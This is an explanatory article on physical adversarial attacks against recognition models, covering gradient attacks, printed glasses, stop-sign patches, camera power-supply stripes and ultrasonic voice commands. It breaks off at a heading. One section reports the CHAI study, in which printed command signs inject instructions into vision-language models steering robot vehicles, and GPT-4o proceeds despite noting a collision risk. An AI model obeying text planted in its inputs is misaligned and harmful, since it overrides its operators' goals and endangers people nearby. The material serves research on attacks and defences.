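# Physical evasion attacks on image, audio and video recognition, and minimax training against them

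## Recognition models, loss functions and adversarial examples

An evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model err by changing its input, while leaving the model itself unchanged. In image, audio and video recognition, the input comes from a camera or a microphone, and the change may be a shift in brightness too faint to notice or a printed sticker on a road sign. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example when the model errs on it but people still perceive it correctly. The change is called the perturbation and is usually written δ. Much of the early research altered image and sound files directly on a computer, whereas a physical attack must still work after a camera or microphone records it. Both kinds of attack use the same mathematics, taken almost unchanged from model training.

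### From scene to decision

A camera turns light into a grid of pixels. In an 8-bit colour image, each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. An image classifier is a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes the list, written x, and computes a probability for each class in a fixed set, such as panda or gibbon. Ordinary software then turns the probabilities into a decision, for instance by choosing the top class or by acting only when its probability passes a threshold.

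An object detector both locates and classifies objects. It produces many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and a later step discards the weak candidates and merges those that overlap. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker must lower the confidence of every candidate box that covers the person. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) therefore rate detectors as harder targets than classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

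For speech, x is the waveform a microphone records by measuring air pressure thousands of times a second. DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network often used in attack research, takes the raw waveform and computes a probability for each character in each short frame of sound, and a decoder then turns these probabilities into a phrase (*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, 2019). To change one word, an attacker has to shift the probabilities in many neighbouring frames.

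A video classifier receives a stack of frames and gives one label to the whole clip, such as the action a person performs in it. Two seconds of colour video at 30 frames a second and 224 by 224 pixels contains about nine million numbers.

### Loss and gradient

Training uses a loss, L(f(x), y), a single number that measures how wrong the model's output f(x) is for an example x with correct label y. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

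The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. A training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its slope, which lowers the loss. Repeating these steps over many examples lowers the average loss.

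The loss depends on the input x as well as on the parameters θ. Training changes θ to lower the loss, but an attacker can hold θ fixed and change x to raise it. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the training gradient, also computes the gradient with respect to x, which gives one slope per pixel value or sound sample. If the slope for a pixel is +0.02 per brightness level, raising that pixel by two levels raises the loss by roughly 0.04. If the slope is negative, the attacker darkens the pixel instead.

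Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that very small changes to an image can make deep classifiers mislabel it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. The method worked on every sample they tried, in every network. The photographs printed in the paper, which were drawn at random, were all classified as "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

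On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds the directions that cause errors.

Vassilev and colleagues trace earlier attacks, on the linear classifiers in spam filters, to 2004 and credit a second group with finding the gradient method independently in 2013. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered malicious PDF files step by step until a detector classified them as harmless. They also observed that an attacker should not stop just across the decision boundary, since the defender could undo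 such an attack by shifting the threshold slightly.

### The permitted set

The attacker's problem in its general form is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations. Without it the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the model would be right to answer "gibbon". S stands in for the requirement that the true label stays the same and, in most research, that people don't notice the change.

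The most common S is the l-infinity bound, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry in δ. It limits how much each number can change, but not how many numbers change. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since brightness cannot go below zero. All 3,072 numbers in a small image may change at once, each by at most about 3% of the full range. An l2 bound instead caps the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels and alter those a lot. Neither bound describes a sticker or a printed shirt very well.

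Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack under the l-infinity bound, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the sign of each entry in the input gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Their example became the field's standard illustration. Changing each pixel by about one brightness level made the network relabel a photograph from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) reproduces these confidence figures. The loss for the correct class rose from 0.55 to at least 5.

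Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why small perturbations can change a model's output so much. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude of m, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 0.96. Moving each input by the same amount randomly up or down would typically change the score by less than 0.02, because the contributions mostly cancel. For a fixed bound on each pixel, the total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

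That last step is open to dispute. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries between pieces than a random direction does. This rules out the literal version of the argument but not every version, because a function can be roughly linear across many pieces. The attacks do not depend on the outcome, since they need only a useful gradient.

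### Projected gradient descent

FGSM trusts the slope at the starting point across the whole distance ε. If the loss surface bends on the way, one large step can miss much of the possible damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. (The attacker is climbing, so "descent" is a misnomer unless one thinks of the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

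xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Three pixel values, 120, 3 and 251, are enough to illustrate the procedure, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

1. The attacker picks a random starting point inside the permitted set, say 125, 2 and 245.
2. Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for each pixel at that point. Suppose the signs are plus, minus, plus.
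3. Each pixel moves by two levels in the direction of its sign, to 127, 0 and 247. All three are still within bounds.
4. The attacker computes the gradient again. If the signs have not changed, the next step gives 129, −2 and 249.
5. The projection repairs this. The first pixel has moved nine levels from its original 120, so it goes back to 128. The second goes back to 0, because no image holds a negative brightness; *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this part value-clipping.
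6. The loop repeats for a fixed number of steps, and the attacker may run it again from other random starting points and keep the worst result.

The extra steps lowered accuracy measurably when Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist such perturbations. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

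PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in S. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better on those networks. But a rare, much worse point that gradients fail to reach could still exist, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation.

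### Goals and access

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any error counts as success. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong output t, and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead of maximising the loss for the correct label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year review of the field, calls untargeted and targeted attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific" respectively. Targeted attacks suit speech recognition because a garbled transcript is usually less useful to an attacker than a chosen command. The loss for speech is connectionist temporal classification, which scores a whole phrase across the possible alignments of its characters with the frames and has a gradient at every point of the waveform. Carlini and Wagner used DeepSpeech in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) to show that such attacks were possible. They hid speech in music, and could also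 make the network transcribe nothing by choosing silence as the target.

All of these methods need the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. An attack with that access is called white-box. Few real attackers have it, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. Doing this one pixel value at a time would take over 3,000 queries for a single gradient of a small image, so much of the research has gone into estimates that need fewer queries. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods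 typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

A transfer attack avoids most of this by computing the perturbation on one model and using it on another. Biggio and colleagues already had their attacker train a surrogate classifier on similar data, labeled if possible by querying the target. It is less obvious why a perturbation should transfer, and early results were uneven. When Szegedy and colleagues fed digits altered for one network to others, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD computed on a separately trained copy of the resistant network left accuracy at 64.2%, against 50.0% for the white-box attack. When computed on a copy with ordinary training, it had little effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. A failed transfer attack is thus weak evidence that a model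 is safe, since the attacker may have used a poor substitute.

Evasion differs from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model is already faulty. A backdoor attack combines the two, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and later includes it in an input to trigger the error.

### Measures of success

Attacks on classifiers are usually measured by their success rate. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines this as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the number tried. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, and a targeted attack only if it produces the chosen class, so targeted rates tend to be lower. The rate also depends on which images are counted. In the twenty-step attack on CIFAR-10, the network was wrong on 54.2%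 of all images, but it would have been wrong on 12.7% without any attack. The attack caused errors on about 47.5% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Either 54.2% or 47.5% can legitimately be reported as the success rate, and papers do not always make clear which kind of figure they use. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, avoids the ambiguity and is 45.8% here.

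Average precision scores a detector on both missed objects and false alarms. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box enough, often by at least half of the area the two boxes jointly cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, as boxes are added in order of decreasing confidence. Suppose a scene holds two people and the detector reports three boxes: a correct one at 0.9 confidence, a false one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.6. Precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and 2/3 for the second, so average precision is 0.83. If an attack makes the second person's box disappear, average precision drops to 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes, and Guo and colleagues list the drop in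 mAP among the common measures of an attack on a detector. But an average over a whole dataset may not show whether an attack succeeded when the attacker only cares about one person or one sign.

Speech researchers measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the model's, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the model outputs "turn lights of", there is one deletion and one substitution in four words, a rate of 50%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. In an untargeted attack, a high rate means success. For a targeted attack, researchers can also compute the rate against the attacker's phrase, in which case zero means the model transcribed that phrase exactly.

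## What makes an attack physically realisable

In the formulas above, the attacker adds δ to x, an existing list of numbers. Outside the laboratory, a camera or microphone produces x by recording a scene, and few attackers can alter the file before it reaches the model. Most have to change something in the physical world and let the sensor record the result.

Let s be the scene, t the conditions of capture (distance, angle, lighting, background noise) and c everything the sensor does to turn a scene into numbers, so that x = c(s, t). The attacker's problem becomes:

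maximise L(f(c(s + δ, t)), y) over all δ in P

Here s + δ is the scene with the attacker's sticker, light or sound in it. If the attacker tampers with the sensor, δ alters c instead of s. P replaces the permitted set S and contains only changes the attacker could make in the world. An attack is physically realisable if its perturbation belongs to P. Four conditions determine whether it does.

A physical attacker must choose δ before capture, without knowing t, so the same δ has to work for whatever t occurs. A digital attacker, by contrast, sees x and computes a perturbation for exactly that x. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides the physical process into four steps: compute the perturbation digitally, manufacture it, let a sensor capture it, and attack the model with the recording. The gradient is available only in the first step,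 and the attack can fail at any of the later ones.

The attacker can also alter only what they have access to. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign may be able to alter the sign, but not the sky behind it or the camera in the car.

Materials and equipment restrict the change further. Printer inks cover only part of the range of colours that a camera can record, and a loudspeaker can play only a limited range of frequencies, up to a maximum volume. A projector can only add light, so it can't produce the darker pixels that a gradient step may require.

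Finally, the change must not arouse suspicion. This is the hardest condition to state exactly, because it depends on who is looking. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, require the attacker to modify only a small part of the object, in a way that resembles ordinary wear. Most people would take a few stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, but a printed poster over the whole sign would look odd. Such a rule limits the attacker, as the bound ε does in a digital attack, but nobody can compute from the pixels whether a change satisfies it.

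The conditions conflict. A larger sticker is easier for a camera to pick up from far away, but passers-by are also more likely to notice it.

### Why whole-image perturbations usually fail

Suppose an attacker wants to alter a road sign as faintly as the panda photograph was altered, by about one brightness level per pixel. If the sign fills 40 by 40 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, the attacker controls only 0.08% of the pixels. The paint would have to vary by 0.4% of the brightness range from one pixel to the next, which is less than the noise of many cameras. The pattern would also have to line up with the pixel grid. If the lens covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees, so turning the camera by that much moves the pattern onto the wrong pixels.

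Sound has the same problem. It travels about two centimetres between samples at 16,000 samples a second, so moving the microphone that far can shift a perturbation by one sample relative to speech from another direction.

In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) also conclude that digital image perturbations are hard for a camera to capture clearly, because they tend to be inconspicuous and spread over the whole image. Physical attackers therefore usually make large changes to a small area, which people may notice.

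Some faint patterns do survive capture by a camera, however. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) computed ordinary digital adversarial examples for an image classifier and showed them to it through a phone camera. A large fraction were still misclassified, even though they were made with no allowance for the camera. The experiment didn't address the problem of access, because the researchers had chosen every pixel of the pictures the phone was pointed at. To do the same to a car, an attacker would have to hang an altered photograph of the road in front of its camera.

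### Realisable attacks and physical attacks

An attack can satisfy all four conditions without anyone carrying it out physically. Wu and colleagues were interested in defence, so they drew their stickers onto digital images of stop signs and ignored viewing angle and printability. They called these attacks "physically realizable" because somebody could make such stickers.

They also argue that the simulated attacker is somewhat stronger than a real one. This seems right for the sticker itself, since the simulated attacker sets each pixel exactly, with no printing error or change of angle. In that respect, a defence that holds against simulated stickers has passed a harder test than real stickers would pose, and an attack tested only in simulation may fail once printed. But a simulation may leave out glare, motion blur or image compression, any of which can cause errors by itself, so a model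 that handles clean simulated stickers may still fail on real ones.

Wu and colleagues use "physical" and "physically realizable" interchangeably for the rest of their paper. Other authors use the terms just as loosely, so readers have to check whether a success rate for a "physical attack" was measured on photographs of altered objects or on digitally edited images.

### Points of entry

Researchers commonly sort physical attacks on vision by where the attacker intervenes. Wei, Tang and colleagues distinguish the object, the camera and the space between them. Splitting the camera into its optics and its electronics is useful because an attacker needs different access to each. The resulting four categories also apply fairly well to attacks on microphones.

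Stickers, patterned clothing and printed spectacle frames change the appearance of the object or person being recognised. The attacker needs no access to the victim's equipment, but the change is in plain view. Objects can also mislead sensors other than cameras. LiDAR, which many self-driving cars use, measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Most earlier attacks on it were active, such as firing false pulses at the sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) instead uses mirrors, which are cheap and passive. A mirror redirects the pulse, but the sensor computes a position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line.

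An attacker can change the light falling on an object, or the sound in the room, without altering the object itself. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row instead of all at once. If a lamp flickers 1,000 times a second and the camera takes 20 milliseconds to record all its rows, the image contains 20 bright bands and 20 dark ones, while a person sees steady light. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) controlled the flicker of LED lamps so that the bands made a classifier output a label they had chosen. They reported targeted success rates of up to 84% across their simulated and physical experiments.

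An attacker can target the optics by putting something on or in front of the lens. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023), a survey, lists translucent lens stickers and interference with the zoom. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study physical damage to the lens rather than designed patterns. Unlike a sticker on a sign, a change to the lens affects everything the camera records, but it requires physical access to the camera.

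The last point of entry is the electronics behind the lens or microphone membrane, where cables and circuit traces behave like radio antennas. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that an attacker can add to the image signal inside a camera by transmitting a signal towards it, without touching the device or visibly changing the scene.

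The boundaries are not always clear. The survey of optical attacks lists the rolling-shutter effect under manipulation of the camera, presumably because the weakness lies there, but Sayles and colleagues never touched the camera, so classifying the attack by where the attacker acts would put it under light. Some attacks need two points of entry. *TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch that stays harmless until a signal aimed at the camera distorts the image in a particular way, so testing the patch without the signal will reveal nothing wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, includes a simulated attack that combines infrared and LiDAR spoofing to mislead a system that relies on several sensors for safety.

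### Five hard cases

Attacks that enter a system at the same point can cause different kinds of failure. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering robots and vehicles, separates adversarial attacks on perception from sensor attacks such as spoofing and jamming. Models that accept written or spoken commands can also be attacked with misleading instructions.

Giving the recording to a careful person roughly distinguishes evasion, sensor spoofing and misleading instructions. If the person gets the right answer and the model doesn't, the attack is evasion. In sensor spoofing, the recording misrepresents the scene, so the person would be misled too. With a misleading instruction, the model reads the recording correctly but acts on the instruction without good reason to trust it. The distinction matters for defence because training a recognition model on altered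 inputs helps only when that model makes the error.

**Stripes and stereo depth.** A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. Nearer points shift more between the images. Distance equals the focal length (in pixels) times the gap between the camera's two lenses, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres, a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every four pixels, the system may match a stripe to its neighbour and compute a shift of 16 pixels (7.5 metres) or 8 pixels (15 metres).

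The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September press release, reports that this confusion affects both conventional depth algorithms and AI models, across several sensors. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern can cause this error if it is in the right place. The press release gives no error rates, and the study is due to be presented at a conference in November.

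This attack easily meets the conditions, since it needs only black and white and few people find stripes suspicious. It isn't spoofing, because the cameras record the scene faithfully. When the depth estimator is a learned model, the attack is evasion, because a person looking at the same images would have other clues to where the vehicle is. The conventional algorithms make the same mistake without any learning, which suggests that the cause is the ambiguity of the matching problem more than any quirk of neural networks. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the error can also occur naturally, for instance with a striped fence. Her team's defences therefore change how the systems handle repeated patterns, instead of just adding training examples.

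*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack, in which the attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a car's LiDAR sensor or camera. Researchers from Munich presented the attack at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, in August 2026. Laskov's post gives no measurements, so it is evidence that the method exists but provides little evidence of how well it works.

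The tape acts through the sensor's optics and requires touching the car, which many threat models rule out. Raising suspicion is a smaller problem, since few owners check their sensors for tape, as Laskov remarks. If the tape shifts the sensor's apparent viewpoint, as its name implies, it is sensor spoofing, because the measurements are wrong before any model processes them and a person working from them would also put the obstacle in the wrong place. A translucent lens sticker with a pattern computed from a classifier's gradient would also act through the optics, but it would be evasion.

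**Stripes through the power supply.** *CamPI* (CVPR 2026) describes an attack that produces stripes in a camera's images by injecting signals into its power supply. The researchers built a software model of the stripes and optimised the signal against image classifiers. In white-box tests on seven classifiers, an optimiser derived from Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack changed the predicted label for 96.80% of test images on average, and for at least 90% on every classifier. The average was 94.14% with PGD and 49.82% with FGSM, which takes only a single step.

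These percentages come from the simulation, so they are results for a realisable attack in the sense of Wu and colleagues. The researchers also produced stripes in all six commercial cameras they tested, and *CamPI* reports that physical trials with optimised signals disrupted recognition as well. The simulated rate shouldn't be read as the rate for those cameras.

The attack enters the way spoofing typically does, by making the electronics add something that was never in the scene. But it is evasion through the sensor, because the attacker chose the stripes to raise the classifier's loss, and a person looking at the striped image can usually still tell what the object is. Training the classifier on such stripes might help it resist them, as might a better filter on the camera's power supply, which the researchers suggest. People at the scene can't see the attack. A guard watching the video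 would see the stripes but might well blame a faulty camera.

**Ultrasonic voice commands.** *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gave voice assistants commands as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Voice-controlled devices filter out ultrasound, but only after the signal has passed through the microphone and amplifier. Both distort the signal slightly because their output is not exactly proportional to their input. This distortion can turn a suitably prepared ultrasonic signal back into ordinary speech, which passes through the filter.

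The researchers tested 16 kinds of device with seven speech recognition systems and counted a success only when the transcript matched the command exactly. Commands got through to nearly all the devices, but the maximum range was 1.75 metres, and for several devices it was less than 20 centimetres. *Inaudible Voice Commands*, a parallel study from the same year, reached a phone from three metres, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites later work that reached 7.6 metres with an array of speakers.

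This attack is physical, but it is sensor spoofing rather than evasion. The microphone records speech that nobody in the room could have heard, and the recogniser makes no mistake, because a person who listened to the recording would also hear a command. Zhang and colleagues compared the word "Hey", as recovered from ultrasound, with the original. The distortion score was 7.6, against 3.1 for normal playback, and speech recognisers typically accept anything below 8. Making the recogniser more accurate would, if anything, help the attacker. As defences, Zhang and colleagues propose changes to the hardware and a separate classifier to detect the traces that the conversion leaves in the sound.

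A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Some experimental robots use that text to decide what to do next. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) printed signs with short commands and placed them where a robot vehicle's camera would see them. They call this a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in its data as an instruction. Their black-box attacker searches for a sign wording and appearance that work across many images.

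In the physical test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model output a command to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL (open model) | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

The comparison lacks a sign with neutral words, so it can't separate the effect of the command from the effect of having a sign there. Results from a simulated drone-landing task help to fill this gap, and suggest that the wording matters a great deal. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded 6.30% of the time with poorly chosen words in an optimised style, 25.50% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.75% when both words and style were optimised.

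GPT-4o's written explanations support the same conclusion, though such explanations may be unreliable. In one, the model read the sign correctly, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The sign acted as a misleading instruction. The attack also involves some evasion, because in one driving scene the word "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and worked in another, although a person would read both signs the same way.

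The weakness of such an attack is that anyone who can read the sign may wonder why it is there. Burbano and colleagues therefore tried signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English in a driving task. The model followed the signs in all three.

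## Making image perturbations survive a camera

A printed pattern changes in at least seven ways before a model receives it. The printer gets the colours slightly wrong. Distance shrinks the pattern until several printed dots fall on one pixel, and a slanted view squeezes it in one direction. The lighting makes it brighter, darker or yellower. Movement and poor focus blur it, the sensor adds random noise, and the camera's software usually discards fine detail by compressing the image as a JPEG.

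Some of these changes destroy many more adversarial examples than others. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tested several of them separately in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, using digital adversarial examples made from 1,000 photographs with ε = 16. They measured the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial examples that the classifier gets right again after the change. Altering brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from two attack methods and fewer than 20% from a third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from attacks that take repeated steps. Changing brightness shifts neighbouring pixels together and mostly preserves the differences between them, while blur averages those differences away.

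Printing error can be much larger than the perturbation itself. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) misled a face recogniser by digitally changing the pixels across a whole face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel.

### Photographed printouts

In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, so the images underwent all the distortions of printing and photography at once. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to cut out the images and restore their shape. The researchers held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the classifier's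 accuracy with ε = 16, and the destruction rate.

| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered images | Photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point. The least-likely-class method also takes repeated steps, but aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It succeeded almost every time on image files but was the least effective of the three attacks on photographs. FGSM, the simplest of the three, was almost as effective on photographs as on files.

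Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which capture destroys more easily. In a further test that supports this, they used only images that the classifier had originally got right and that the attack had then made it misclassify with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate for the basic iterative method rose to 60.0%, although one would expect these attacks to survive better. An attacker who optimises harder on digital files may therefore produce a print that is less likely to fool the classifier.

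Putting the real printer and camera inside the optimisation avoids this. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment on six images, with ε between 2 and 16. Printing is not differentiable, so the researchers used a straight-through estimator. They printed and photographed the current image, computed the loss from the classifier's output on the photograph, and then calculated the gradient as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged. After 113 printouts, accuracy on the photographs had fallen to zero in many cases. The same images were weak attacks when the researchers fed the files directly to the classifier, presumably because the perturbations were fitted to that printer and phone. Even so, the researchers name printing distortion as the major obstacle.

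### Glasses, smoothness and printability

Sharif and colleagues designed an attack that a person could wear. They printed patterns on paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them to the front of ordinary spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. To make a pattern work in more than one photograph, they optimised it over a set of photographs of the wearer, and at each step shifted the frames at random by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees.

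They also added two penalties to the objective. The first discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to record accurately. It is the total variation of the pattern:

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Here δᵢ,ⱼ is the value in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels. A flat colour has a total variation of zero. In a chequerboard of zeros and ones, every pixel away from the edge adds √2, the maximum for values between 0 and 1.

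The second penalty is the non-printability score (NPS). To find out which colours their printer could produce, Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it, and reduced the result to a set P of 30 representative colours. The score of a colour c is the product of its distances from all of them:

NPS(c) = Π |c − p| over all p in P

If the colour c is in P, the set of printable colours, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. Suppose a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.2 would score 0, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a pure white pixel, 1.0, would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The penalty for a pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. Even printable colours come out slightly wrong, so the researchers also recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour requested. They then requested the colour whose printed result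 was closest to the one they wanted.

To impersonate a person t, the attacker then minimises:

Σ L(f(x + δ), t) over the wearer's photographs x, plus κ₁·TV(δ) + κ₂·NPS(δ)

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty, and Sharif and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.25.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and took 30 to 50 photographs per session. They tested two networks, one that could recognise ten people and another that could recognise 143. When the wearer was only trying to avoid recognition, the glasses worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, including one in which a man impersonated the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two succeeded in about 16%. Requiring a minimum confidence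 for a match would have blocked those two attempts entirely and cut the success rate of the Jovovich impersonation from 88% to 48%.

One wearer couldn't fool the smaller network at all with the ordinary frames, and needed frames that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was its only training subject who wore them. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later claimed to have made frames that were more robust and less conspicuous (*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, 2019).

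### The objection from changing viewpoint

In both 2016 experiments, the camera faced the pattern almost straight on, from a nearly constant distance. A car's camera captures a road sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that this variation would defeat most attacks.

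In one experiment, researchers digitally altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector. They set the perturbation bound at ε = 51, several times larger than in most research, to rule out a weak attack as the reason for any failure. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with repeated gradient steps. At a metre and a half, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

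Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one drive, it misidentified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would still stop.

Lu and colleagues also computed FGSM perturbations on a traffic-sign classifier and tested the prints on YOLO. These perturbations worked better from farther away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the clean ones, while at 0.5 metres it detected 47% and 67%. The researchers concluded that a perturbation works best at one particular distance and loses its effect at others. They asked whether anyone could construct one that worked under most viewing conditions, and thought that if not, adversarial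 examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The experiment did not settle that question, because Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation for a single view. They also conceded that their attack on the detector was not ideal, since it was designed to change all of YOLO's outputs rather than focus on its confidence in the stop sign.

### Expectation over transformation

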